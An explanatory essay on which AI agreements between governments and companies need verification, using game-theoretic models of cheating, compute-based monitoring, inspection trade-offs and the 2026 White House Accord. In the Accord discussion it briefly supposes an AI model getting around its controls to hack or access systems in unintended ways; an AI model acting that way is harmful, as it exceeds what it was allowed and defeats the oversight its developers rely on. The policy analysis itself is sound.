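# Which AI agreements need verification, and which need only transparency or information sharing

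## What AI agreements promise and what verification means

An AI agreement is a set of promises, or commitments, about how its parties will build, test, use or report on artificial intelligence. Governments make such agreements with one another, companies make them with rivals, and a company may make one with its own government. Verification is any process by which one party can judge whether another is keeping a commitment, using evidence beyond the other's word. A single agreement can contain both commitments that work fairly well without verification and commitments that are worth almost nothing without it.

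In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to open a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The two governments' published wording, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), includes no way to check whether a side that stays silent has something to report. The channel can still be useful. If one government doesn't report an incident, the other is roughly where it was before the channel existed, and perhaps a little worse off if it took the silence to mean that nothing had happened.

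In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty with a very different promise: a global cap on compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI. The UN Scientific Advisory Board cites their paper in *Verification of Frontier AI*. If one state stayed under the cap while a rival secretly exceeded it, the rival would gain a lead. Few governments would accept such a treaty on trust. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that an agreement is unlikely to have much effect on what states do if nobody can detect violations.

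A commitment needs more checking the more a party could gain by secretly breaking it. The kind of commitment is only a rough guide to how much checking it needs. A promise to report incidents may need close checking if an honest report would force a company to withdraw a profitable product, while a cap set far above anything anyone plans to build needs hardly any. This is a hypothesis that has to be tested against the record of each kind of commitment.

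### Four kinds of commitment

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published a framework, aimed mainly at the US federal government, for regulating the most capable AI developers. The framework includes three of the four kinds of commitment, according to the Decoder article *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

An *information-sharing commitment* is a promise to tell named parties about something, such as an incident or the findings of a safety study. Under the framework, a developer would have to report serious security incidents to a government agency within 15 days.

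A *transparency commitment* is a promise to publish or disclose something about one's own AI work. The framework would require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months. Publication differs from information sharing mainly in its audience. A report to an agency can stay confidential, but anyone can read a published one, including people with a motive to look for weaknesses.

*Independent evaluation* means that people outside a developer's control examine its models or practices. The framework would require each developer it covers to hire at least one independent evaluator within six months of the rules taking effect. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) by committing the company to *embedded evaluators*, outsiders with continuing, employee-like access. Part of their job is to confirm that the company keeps its other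 safety promises, so independent evaluation is both a commitment and a way to verify other commitments.

A *measurable limit* is a promise to stay below a stated quantity, and the compute cap is the plainest example. Limits on speed are also measurable limits. Amodei's later outline for legislation includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Such a wait is a form of *pacing*, which means deliberately delaying when developers build AI systems of a given capability.

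Some numbers in an agreement determine who it covers, not what they may do. Anthropic's framework would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP, a unit of computation explained below, and that also pass a threshold of revenue or research spending. It would not require anyone to stay under 10^25 FLOP, but a developer that wanted to avoid the framework's obligations would have a reason to understate how much computation it used.

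Some promises fit none of the four kinds. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). The agreement is a rule of conduct that sets no quantity to measure, and neither side has offered to publish anything or let anyone in to check. Such a commitment can badly need checking, but Harack and colleagues rate the regulation of AI-enabled weapons as verifiable only to a very limited degree today, and they expect five years of serious effort to improve that only somewhat.

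### Verification, monitoring, enforcement and trust

People use these words loosely, and specialists don't all define them the same way. Harack and colleagues define verification as any process by which the members of an agreement can assess each other's compliance, and they deliberately include activities that others call reporting or monitoring. The UN Scientific Advisory Board uses the word for one party's ability to attest to another's actions. Its definition also covers any relevant claim about an AI system outside an agreement, such as the claim that a developer ran a particular safety test.

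For drafting a clause, it is more useful to define verification narrowly and separate it from monitoring and enforcement. *Monitoring* is gathering information. *Verification* is judging from that information whether a party has kept its commitment. *Enforcement* is whatever follows a finding that it has not. Under a cap on training, for example, a meter that records a data centre's power use is a monitoring device. An expert panel that compares the record with the cap and decides whether a forbidden training run could have taken place is doing verification. If the panel finds a breach, a chip supplier that stops deliveries in response is enforcing the agreement.

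These activities can occur separately. A government can monitor a rival's data centres for years without any agreement to verify. It can also verify a breach and have no remedy except to leave the agreement. The UN board lists three functions of verification: detecting non-compliance, deterring it, and building confidence by letting honest parties demonstrate that they comply. Good evidence is enough for detection and confidence-building, but deterrence also requires a party to expect harmful consequences if it is caught.

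*Trust* is reliance without that evidence. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that verification allows both countries to slow automated AI development without naively trusting one another. Verification still requires some trust, because somebody has to rely on the meter, the people who installed it and the software that reads it. The UN board therefore calls for several countries to audit the hardware and software used in verification, so that each can be confident that nobody has hidden a back door in them.

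### Proving and checking

Harack and colleagues call the party trying to demonstrate its compliance the Prover and the party examining the evidence the Verifier. Under some agreements, each state has to be both at once.

The Prover normally begins with a declaration, such as a list of its large data centres and the number of chips in each. A declaration can fail on *correctness*, because something in it is false, or on *completeness*, because it leaves out something the Prover should have declared. Suppose a state gives the right number of chips for three data centres but omits a fourth. An inspector who visits the three listed sites will find every figure accurate and may accept the declaration. To catch the omission, the Verifier needs some way to find undeclared sites, which is usually harder than checking the declared ones.

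Unilateral verification relies on methods that need no cooperation from the Prover, such as satellite imagery and intelligence operations. Arms-control specialists call a state's own ways of observing another state *national technical means*. Harack and colleagues consider them crucial against false or incomplete declarations, because they make it riskier to run an undeclared site. These methods can show the broad outlines of a rival's investment in computing and electrical power, but a satellite image of a data centre does not show what the machines inside are computing. Harack and colleagues think even cyber-espionage is unlikely to give reliable, continuing access to the details of all the computations in a rival's data centres.

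Cooperative verification fills that gap with the Prover's help, such as admitting inspectors, installing measuring devices or running agreed tests. Its main weakness is that the Prover can influence what the Verifier sees. The two approaches therefore work best together, with the Verifier using cooperative access to check the Prover's declarations and national technical means to look for anything undeclared.

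Some past arms agreements were built around what the parties could check. According to Harack and colleagues, new ways of verifying missiles towards the end of the Cold War made more arms-control deals realistic and eventually made the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible. Nuclear non-proliferation treaties rely on monitoring uranium supplies and enrichment facilities. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* concludes from such cases that verification usually focuses on an ingredient that a dangerous technology requires.

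### Who promises to whom

How parties can check compliance depends a good deal on who they are. States have intelligence services and satellites, but usually no higher authority that can compel a rival to allow inspections. Amodei puts coordination with authoritarian governments last among his three steps and links this to the difficulty of verifying compliance. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* summarises his concern as the risk of secret non-compliance.

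*Companies* have no satellites and no power to search a competitor's offices, but they can agree to admit the same kind of outside evaluator. When Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, answered that "we will do the same", as Prothom Alo reports in *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. Joint limits on the pace of development are legally harder because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves. Amodei expects that some forms of coordination will need government support.

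The parties are much less equal when the agreement is between *a company and its government*. A government can write the promise into law, demand records and punish a false answer. Amodei draws a comparison with banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. But many existing rules start with companies' reports on themselves, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that such reports do not replace outside oversight.

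One of these relationships can also depend on another. Private companies build most of the leading American models, so the reliability of a promise by Washington to Beijing depends on how much Washington knows about its own companies. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the two governments can notify each other of AI incidents, each needs a domestic system that requires its major AI companies to report them.

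### Why so much depends on chips

A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers. *Training* sets those numbers. A computer runs examples through the model, measures how far its output is from the desired one, adjusts the numbers slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. *Inference* is using the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. One answer takes far less calculation than training, but a popular model answers millions of people.

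Both activities consist mostly of huge amounts of simple arithmetic. Specialised AI chips do this arithmetic much faster than ordinary processors, and developers link thousands of these chips in data centres that supply power and cooling.

A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. The total sets no deadline: slow chips can reach it too, if they run for long enough. If a developer has N chips, each capable of s operations per second, then in t seconds it can perform at most

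N × s × t

operations. Take a round figure of 10^15 operations per second for one chip. A single chip would need more than three centuries to reach the 10^25 FLOP in Anthropic's framework. Ten thousand chips would get there in under twelve days at full speed, and real runs take longer because chips seldom work at full speed. A Verifier who knows how many chips a party has, and how fast they are, therefore has a ceiling on the training that party could have done in a given period.

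No comparable calculation exists for data and algorithms (the methods a developer uses to train a model), the other main ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy a data set or an algorithm and send it abroad without removing the original, whereas chips are physical objects that somebody has to manufacture, ship, house and power. The UN board adds that one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Demand is also large and growing, since the compute used to train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, has roughly doubled every six months for a decade.

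Chips are easier to count, but the count has weaknesses. Harack and colleagues point out that the most powerful gaming graphics processors are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. A developer can also rent computing capacity in another country. Better algorithms reduce the FLOP needed for a given capability, so Anthropic's framework proposes reviewing its thresholds annually and eventually moving to measures of capability. Even an accurate chip count measures only how much computing a party could have done, since the same chips can train a new model or run an old one.

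## First test: would a party gain by cheating in secret?

Would a party still comply with a clause of an agreement if the other side kept it and nobody would ever find out what this party did? If so, the clause needs no verification to deter cheating. If the party would do better by breaking the clause in secret, the agreement needs some threat to deter it, and the threat only works if a breach is likely enough to be detected.

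### Coordination problems and prisoner's dilemmas

In a *coordination problem*, each side wants to comply as long as the other does. A state that ignored shared air traffic rules would endanger its own aircraft, so states have little reason to cheat. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side gains by breaking the deal whatever the other does, even though both would rather see everyone keep it than everyone break it.

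Changing a single payoff can remove the gain from cheating on a rival that complies. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two states agree to a limit on AI. Each gets a benefit of 1 a year if both keep the limit and 0 if both ignore it. A state that cheats while the other complies gets 4, and the other loses 3. Each state does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose that a secretly built system would be so dangerous to its owner that cheating on a compliant rival brings only 0.5. A state will now comply if it expects the other to comply, but it will still cheat if it expects the other to cheat, since 0 is better than losing 3. Neither state needs to be deterred, but each may need reassurance about the other's plans, which exchanging information can help provide.

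International-relations scholars have argued about this distinction for decades. Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, argued that coordination agreements enforce themselves and can rest on conventions, while "collaboration", his word for escaping a prisoner's dilemma, needs mechanisms to monitor for cheating. By his standard, an agreement enforces itself only if a breach immediately and directly harms the party that commits it, so an agreement that holds only because the parties fear retaliation does not qualify. He classed the US-Soviet strategic arms talks as collaboration, and radio and air traffic conventions as coordination. Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, criticized scholars for treating the prisoner's dilemma as the only problem of cooperation, though he meant the coordination model to supplement it, not replace it.

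Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, thought it a mistake to sort whole subjects into coordination problems and problems where a party gains by cheating. Almost any agreement starts with bargaining, because there are many ways to write it and the parties prefer different ones. Once they have settled on terms, at least one of them usually has a reason to renege. This is a reason to apply the test to single clauses. When two governments set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, choosing a common format for the reports is a coordination problem, but either government may gain by hiding an embarrassing incident.

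He also noticed a selection effect. States have no reason to negotiate seriously if they expect to be unable to monitor or enforce any deal, so serious negotiations tend to happen where monitoring and enforcement looked feasible from the start. Past arms control successes are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that states could verify a limit on AI.

The same AI race can fall on either side of the line, depending on what the parties believe about the danger. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that each choose between a careful baseline and an accelerated path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for people on most or all economic and military tasks that require thinking. Let A be the value of getting there first and B the value of coming second. Let x, which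 is below one half, be the chance that a careful country beats an accelerating one, and let c be the harm that both suffer if either accelerates. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a coordination problem when the left side is smaller than c. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the left side is 2. If both governments put the harm at 1, each wants to accelerate regardless. If both put it at 3, each is content to be careful as long as the other is.

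The model assumes that both countries assess the risks and rewards in the same way, and Abraham and colleagues list differing perceptions among its omissions. In practice, a rival may see them differently, so a government that fears catastrophe can't infer from its own fear that its rival has nothing to gain by cheating.

### How likely detection has to be

When cheating does pay, a party may still comply because it expects to deal with the other side again. Suppose the parties decide every year whether to keep the agreement. If one catches the other cheating, cooperation ends for good. Three quantities then determine whether cheating is worthwhile:

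- g is what a party gains by cheating for one year while the other complies.
- L is what it loses in each later year once cooperation has ended.
- d is the discount factor, the weight it gives to next year's benefits compared with this year's. At d = 0.9, a benefit next year is worth 90% of the same benefit now.

The losses start a year after the cheating and go on indefinitely. Their value today is dL + d²L + d³L and so on, which adds up to dL/(1 − d). If the other side detects cheating with probability p, the cheater expects to lose p times that sum. It complies when the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

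g ≤ p × dL/(1 − d)

Solving for p gives the lowest probability of detection that deters cheating:

p = g(1 − d)/(dL)

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, cheating raised a state's benefit from 1 to 4, so g is 3, and the end of cooperation lowered its benefit by 1 a year, so L is 1. At d = 0.9 the formula gives p = 1/3, so the other side can miss two breaches out of three and still deter cheating. A party that means to cheat every year until somebody catches it faces the same threshold, because it makes the same calculation each year.

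When d is below 0.75, the formula gives a required probability of detection above 1, so no amount of verification is enough. At d = 0.6, for example, p = 2. If g is zero or less, as in a coordination problem, the required probability is zero.

Faster detection can sometimes make an agreement workable when more reliable detection can't. The formula assumes that a cheater has a full year before anyone responds. Fearon treats that delay as the measure of how hard an agreement is to monitor, and he points out that if states could detect and answer a breach instantly, cheating would bring no short-term gain. Suppose that in the case with d = 0.6 the parties could detect and respond within six months. The discount factor for half a year is the square root of 0.6, about 0.77, while g and L both halve. The needed probability of detection then drops from 2, which is impossible, to about 0.87, which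 is demanding but possible.

The formula also optimistically assumes no false alarms. If honest conduct set off an alarm in 5% of years, and each alarm ended the agreement, cooperation would be worth less and the needed probability in the d = 0.9 case would rise from 33% to about 53%. Parties can reduce this effect by investigating an alarm before they act on it, but the investigation takes time, which benefits a real cheater.

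A more basic objection is that the threat to end cooperation may not deter cheating. Stein doubted that repeated play often produces cooperation between states, because they worry about surviving to the next round and the stakes are usually so high that fear of exploitation prevails. Fearon adds that tit-for-tat can fail when today's cheating changes tomorrow's balance of power, since the injured side may no longer be able to retaliate effectively. AI may be such a case. If a year of secret research gave one country a lasting lead, ending cooperation afterwards might do it very little harm. L would then be close to zero, and the needed probability would rise above 1 however patient the parties were.

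### Shared catastrophe and the approach of AGI

RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, 2026) covers two possibilities that the simple formula leaves out. Cheating may hurt the cheater, and the arrival of AGI may end the game.

The model has two stages. In the first, each state chooses how much oversight to impose on its own AI industry, beyond what it would want for domestic reasons. In the second, the states meet repeatedly until AGI arrives, and in each period a state can comply, race openly or cheat covertly. The stages are linked because a government can prove its companies' compliance to a rival only if it can see what those companies are doing.

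Fear of catastrophe helps deter cheating. A state that expects to share in a disaster caused by its own cheating has a smaller net gain from cheating (a lower g). But the fear has to outweigh everything the state would gain by getting ahead. Sytsma and Moon conclude that it does not deter purely positional cheating, where the aim is to reach AGI first, and that this kind requires detection. For instance, warnings about shared risk would do little to deter a state that believes its secret project is safe enough and that being second is the real danger.

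Verification also deters less as AGI seems nearer, because there is less time left to punish a cheater. Suppose a state would discount next year's benefits by a factor of 0.95 if it were sure the rivalry would continue, and suppose that punishment stops mattering once AGI arrives. If the state thinks AGI has a 5% chance of arriving within the year, its effective discount factor in the formula is about 0.9, and in the running example a one-in-three chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. At a chance of about 21%, the factor falls to 0.75, and only certain detection is enough. At 37%, it is about 0.6, and annual checks can't deter cheating at all. These percentages are illustrative, but they show that a change in expectations can undo an agreement even if inspections stay the same.

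The earlier model by Abraham and colleagues has a similar threshold even without covert cheating. In one version, each country chooses either to accelerate or to be careful, keeps to that choice until AGI arrives, and benefits from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. Suppose accelerating brings a net gain of 1 when AGI arrives, while being careful brings 0.5 more than accelerating in each round before that. Both countries stay careful only if the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below one third.

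Sytsma and Moon therefore recommend that states develop instruments that tie what a country gets after AGI to how it behaved before. They want these in place early, while detection and punishment can still back them up. For example, a country might be promised a share in the benefits of AGI that it forfeits if it cheats. But the country that holds the technology would have to honour that promise after AGI arrives, when it may have little reason to.

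The results depend on assumptions that another modeller could change. In Sytsma and Moon's model, states suffer at least some of the harm from a catastrophe they cause, and they can be punished only until AGI arrives. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also from RAND, finds that repeated play, destabilising new weapons and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike all worsen the rivalry between the United States and China. Conditions for cooperation might appear in his models only once he adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse or loss of control. Neither analysis is based on observations of how governments have behaved on the way to AGI.

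### A pause that becomes harder to police

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), by Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, models how long a verified pause could last. In the model, a leading country and a follower six months behind it both stop trying to build more capable AI but continue safety research. The follower has been making most of its progress by absorbing what the leader learns, and there is less to absorb as the gap closes, so it would need about 12 months, not six, to catch a leader that has stopped.

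The leader proposes a level of monitoring, which the follower can accept or refuse. Refusal leads to an open race. If the follower accepts, both countries pay for the monitoring up front, and each then decides whether to pause or secretly advance. If monitoring exposes a secret advance in time, the other country can restart its own programme, but if it does so too late, the cheater keeps its advantage.

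Before the cost of monitoring, each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 from a race. A secret advance brings 3.2 if it goes unanswered, and only the race payoff of 1.0 if the other side finds it in time. The chance of a timely finding therefore has to be at least

(3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0) = 0.7/2.2

or about 32%. Deterring a cheater is not the same as stopping one, though. At that level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about 68% of the time.

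Neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing. At first, that is more than enough. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, doubling every six months in the example, so a secret programme that starts later can move faster. The follower then needs less time to catch up, even though the visible gap between the countries has not changed. This leaves less time to find a breach, so the countries have to pay for more intensive monitoring.

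| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Each country's payoff after paying for monitoring | Payoff from a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 | 1.0 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 | 1.0 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 | 1.0 |

In the model, cooperation can hold through month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. After that, the countries could still deter cheating, but the burden of monitoring would outweigh the agreement's benefits. Even before then, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed, because mutual racing is also an equilibrium throughout.

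The date is sensitive to Gan's inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, while doubling the cost prevents the agreement from starting. The date falls to month 10.9 either if the leader needs two months to restart its programme after a finding or if computing power doubles every three months instead of six. A follower that has as much computing power as the leader, but is still six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement with it would be possible at the baseline cost of monitoring. Rivals of nearly equal strength are therefore the hardest to hold to a pause.

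The result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is the set of national payoffs, which Gan chose for illustration. He says that no evidence guides the values he puts on survival and strategic control. The second is that the leader loses decisively once the follower passes it during the pause. In the same calibration, a follower that cheated from the first day would pass the leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still reach the most advanced level first. If reaching that level first is what matters, the follower's cheating would not be decisive and the 18.9-month limit would not apply. Gan's cost of monitoring also leaves out the secrets that inspections might expose, since it covers only resources. The 18.9-month figure is best read as an example of how a time limit arises, not as a forecast for any real pair of states.

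Gan also finds that fear of catastrophe can make a state less willing to punish cheating, as well as less willing to cheat, the effect Sytsma and Moon describe. The payoffs above assume fairly mild risks. When he uses the risks from the scenario behind his calibration, a race that starts at the beginning of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather stay paused than answer a secret advance by racing, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and cooperation can hold from then until month 10.4.

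### When a court or regulator can do the checking

So far the only punishment has been the end of cooperation. Companies usually live under governments that can impose others. If a regulator or court can make a cheater pay a penalty F, valued at the time of the breach, the needed probability of detection becomes

p = g/[dL/(1 − d) + F]

In the case where no verification could deter cheating (g = 3, L = 1 and d = 0.6), a penalty of 6 lowers the needed probability of detection from 2 to 0.4. Even if the companies placed no value on their future dealings with each other (L = 0), the same penalty would deter cheating if the chance of detection were at least one half.

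Two AI companies in the same country may not need to inspect each other. Suppose each promises to publish accurate risk reports. If a false report can lead to a fine, an investor lawsuit or prosecution, each company has a reason to tell the truth even if its competitor never checks. A regulator that can demand records can also examine both companies without revealing either one's secrets to the other. If the promise is in a contract, a court may award damages for breaking it. But a contract is of little use for a joint slowdown that competition law forbids.

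Legal enforcement still depends on someone finding the breach. An authority checks the companies instead of the companies checking each other, and it needs staff, access and people willing to come forward. The think tank IFP recommends that the US Congress legislate on incident reporting and whistleblower protection for companies that automate their AI research. It also proposes a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that would help the government understand such work. A large penalty deters little if the regulator can't find out that a report was false, or if a government is reluctant to punish a company it regards as a national champion. A fine large enough to deter a company from hiding one incident may not deter it from secretly breaching a cap on research compute if it expects the breach to win it the market.

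Rival states have no such authority above them, and in Fearon's model the only penalty for a breach is the loss of future cooperation. A treaty can set up a tribunal, but a powerful state that has decided to cheat can usually ignore the tribunal's ruling, so F is close to zero for the clauses that matter most. Deterrence then depends on L, on how patient the parties are, and on how well they can detect a breach themselves.

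Domestic law can still reassure a rival about private companies, which is why Sytsma and Moon regard registries of computing power, licensing and facility audits as part of a country's security. But such laws don't protect China from a secret project that the American government has approved, and the United States would have the same worry about China.

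## Second test: can a breach be seen, and at what cost in secrets?

The first test gives the chance of detection needed to deter a cheater. Whether a Verifier can reach that chance depends on whether a breach would leave evidence and how many other secrets the Prover would reveal by letting someone look for it.

### From a belief to a claim that evidence could refute

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is 308 words long, according to KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces most of the text, which describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and keeps them from breaking into computer systems. An internal team checks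 that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent committee of the board oversees all three layers.

The signatories wrote that "we believe each company should implement" these layers. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a negotiator who worked for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for security risks, criticises the words "believe" and "should". By law, CFIUS's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. A statement of what a company believes it should do can't be proven false, because a company that has built none of the four layers can still believe that it should. The negotiator found "will" only where the companies promise to meet regularly to set standards. The text ends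 by saying that the companies "are committed to doing this", which is more than an opinion, but "this" is only as precise as the layers it refers to.

The promise to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" would be effective if everyone kept it, but it is hard to verify. What counts as "unintended" depends on what the company had in mind, and after a break-in the company could say that its controls were robust and the model had found a way around them that nobody could have foreseen. Monitoring would need records, which the clause doesn't require anyone to keep or hand over. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the document contains no penalties and names no federal agency to supervise compliance.

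To make such a promise refutable, a drafter has to settle who must do what, in what quantity, by when, and how anyone will measure it. One possible version covers AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools:

> From 31 January 2027, each signatory will keep a list of permitted outside systems and a log of all network connections for every run in which it trains or tests an AI agent. No agent will connect to a system that is not on the list for its run. Every quarter, an outside auditor will draw 200 runs at random from the data centres' records of chip use and compare each log with its list.

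A breach is now a fact that two people can agree on: an unlisted address in a log, or a run with no log. Drawing the sample from records of chip use, and not from the company's own list of runs, helps the auditor to find runs that the company left out. The size of the sample determines how much the check can catch. If a fraction f of runs contains a forbidden connection, a sample of n runs will include at least one of them with probability

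1 − (1 − f)^n

An auditor who checks 200 runs has about an 87% chance of detecting a breach if one run in a hundred breaks the rule, but only 18% if one in a thousand does. In the running example from the first test, a one-in-three chance of detection was enough to deter cheating. If one run in a thousand breaks the rule, the auditor would need to check about 406 runs to have that chance. These figures assume that nobody has altered the logs.

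The new clause also covers less than the old one. If an agent attacked a listed system, or used one to reach an unlisted system, its log would contain no forbidden address. A more precise clause makes a breach easier to prove, but companies might obey its wording while the harm continues.

The signatories have already made parts of the Accord more precise. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed in December to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Anyone with access to a company can check whether it hired an auditor on time, but whether its standards are good enough is a matter of opinion until someone defines the minimum. The companies also "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the end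 of January, wording that lets a company miss the date and still claim it kept the commitment.

### The case for a loose accord

The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* defends the Accord's flexibility because AI changes quickly, and a clause prescribing a particular test could force companies to keep running it after it stops being useful. Cato also welcomes the companies' freedom to choose their auditors without a government licensing scheme. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, adds in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026) that companies have their own reasons to comply, since they want a sceptical public to trust their products and many of their employees worry about the risks.

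Mehta and Cato also point to a possible penalty. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, and a company that breaks a public promise may be deceiving its customers. But this works best for exact promises, because the FTC has to show that the facts contradict what the company said. The AI governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky observes in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* that the Accord leaves "alignment" and "robust internal controls" undefined. This vagueness gives companies room to adapt, but it also weakens the main legal remedy that the Accord's defenders have in mind.

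The argument about obsolete tests is stronger, although a drafter can answer much of it by setting the procedure in the clause and letting the parties revise the numbers every year. A loose text can also be a first step. Six competitors signed this one, and within ten weeks they had accepted dates. But Ben Buchanan, who helped write similar voluntary pledges for the Biden administration in 2023, told Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, that the drafters knew even then that pledges alone would not be enough.

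Even in arms control, nearly 40% of agreements operate with no oversight, according to Uppsala University (2026), which considers them fragile. The figure alone doesn't show that oversight would have saved them, because states may also leave it out when nobody has much reason to cheat.

### What a Verifier learns besides compliance

Checking compliance with even a precise clause can endanger the party under inspection. An inspector who counts the tanks in a depot also learns where the depot is, how well it is guarded and how quickly the tanks could leave. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman base their explanation on this *transparency-security trade-off*. A state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but that access can also reveal the rival's weaknesses, which the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. One of their cases is Iraq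 after the 1991 Gulf War. Its government could prove that it had disarmed only by opening sites to inspectors, and what they learned could help the United States plan an attack.

An agreement is possible only if the Prover can tolerate the least access that would satisfy the Verifier. Otherwise the two sides can't agree, even when both would rather have the limit than go without it.

Technology with both civilian and military uses can raise the access the Verifier needs and lower the access the Prover can tolerate. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) separates two properties of such technology. The first is how easily an outsider can tell its military use from its civilian use. When this is hard, the Verifier needs more access because it has to look more closely. The second is how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. When it is used throughout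 both, the Prover can tolerate less access because a close look exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) illustrates the difference by comparing missiles with biotechnology. A missile silo is large and immobile and has no civilian purpose, so satellites can do much of the monitoring. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may contain many valuable commercial processes.

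Large AI data centres fall between the two. They are easy to see and use a lot of power, but the same cluster of chips may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. To confirm that a training run stayed below a limit, a monitor might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. Daley points out that the answers could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work.

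### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem in early 1963, when they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from a natural tremor, so inspectors would need to visit the sites of some suspicious events. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Daley stresses that neither number came from a seismologist. Each was a judgement about how much doubt a government should accept. Each inspection would also have given the visiting side a chance to spy.

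An example with invented figures shows why science could not have settled the matter. Suppose there are 30 unexplained tremors in a year, and inspectors visit a random selection of them and always recognise a test site when they reach it.

| Secret tests among the 30 tremors | Chance of catching at least one with three inspections | With seven inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 23% |
| 5 | 43% | 76% |

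If a one-in-three chance of detection deters cheating, three inspections are enough for a government that thinks a rival would need a series of tests to gain anything, but seven are too few for a government that fears a single test. The seismology is the same for both governments, but they differ over what a breach would be worth and how much risk they can accept.

The negotiators had other disagreements too, and the comprehensive ban failed. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could monitor from outside. They reached agreement by leaving out underground tests, since a ban on those required intrusive inspection, and the superpowers went on testing underground for decades. Drafters of an AI agreement can also leave out whatever requires intrusive inspection, provided that everyone understands what remains unrestricted.

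People who oppose an agreement can exploit any remaining doubt about whether a breach would be detected. Daley takes an example from Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification. A state could muffle an underground nuclear explosion by setting it off inside a huge cavity, but the method's usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces the work would leave. Opponents of a test ban assumed the conditions that made evasion easiest and treated any remaining possibility of it as fatal to the ban. Supporters emphasised how difficult evasion would be and what would happen to a state that was caught.

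A limit on compute would raise similar questions. Someone would have to decide how large a secret training run the verification system must be able to find, how quickly it must find one, and what to do about a run that a developer splits among several countries.

### Do these problems feed one another?

Daley argues that in AI, fear of espionage and demands for proof of compliance make each other worse. He imagines an agreement between the United States and China under which neither may conduct a training run above a certain size without declaring it and accepting monitoring. Fear of espionage leads each country to restrict the data it hands over, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. Domestic opponents use this uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of espionage.

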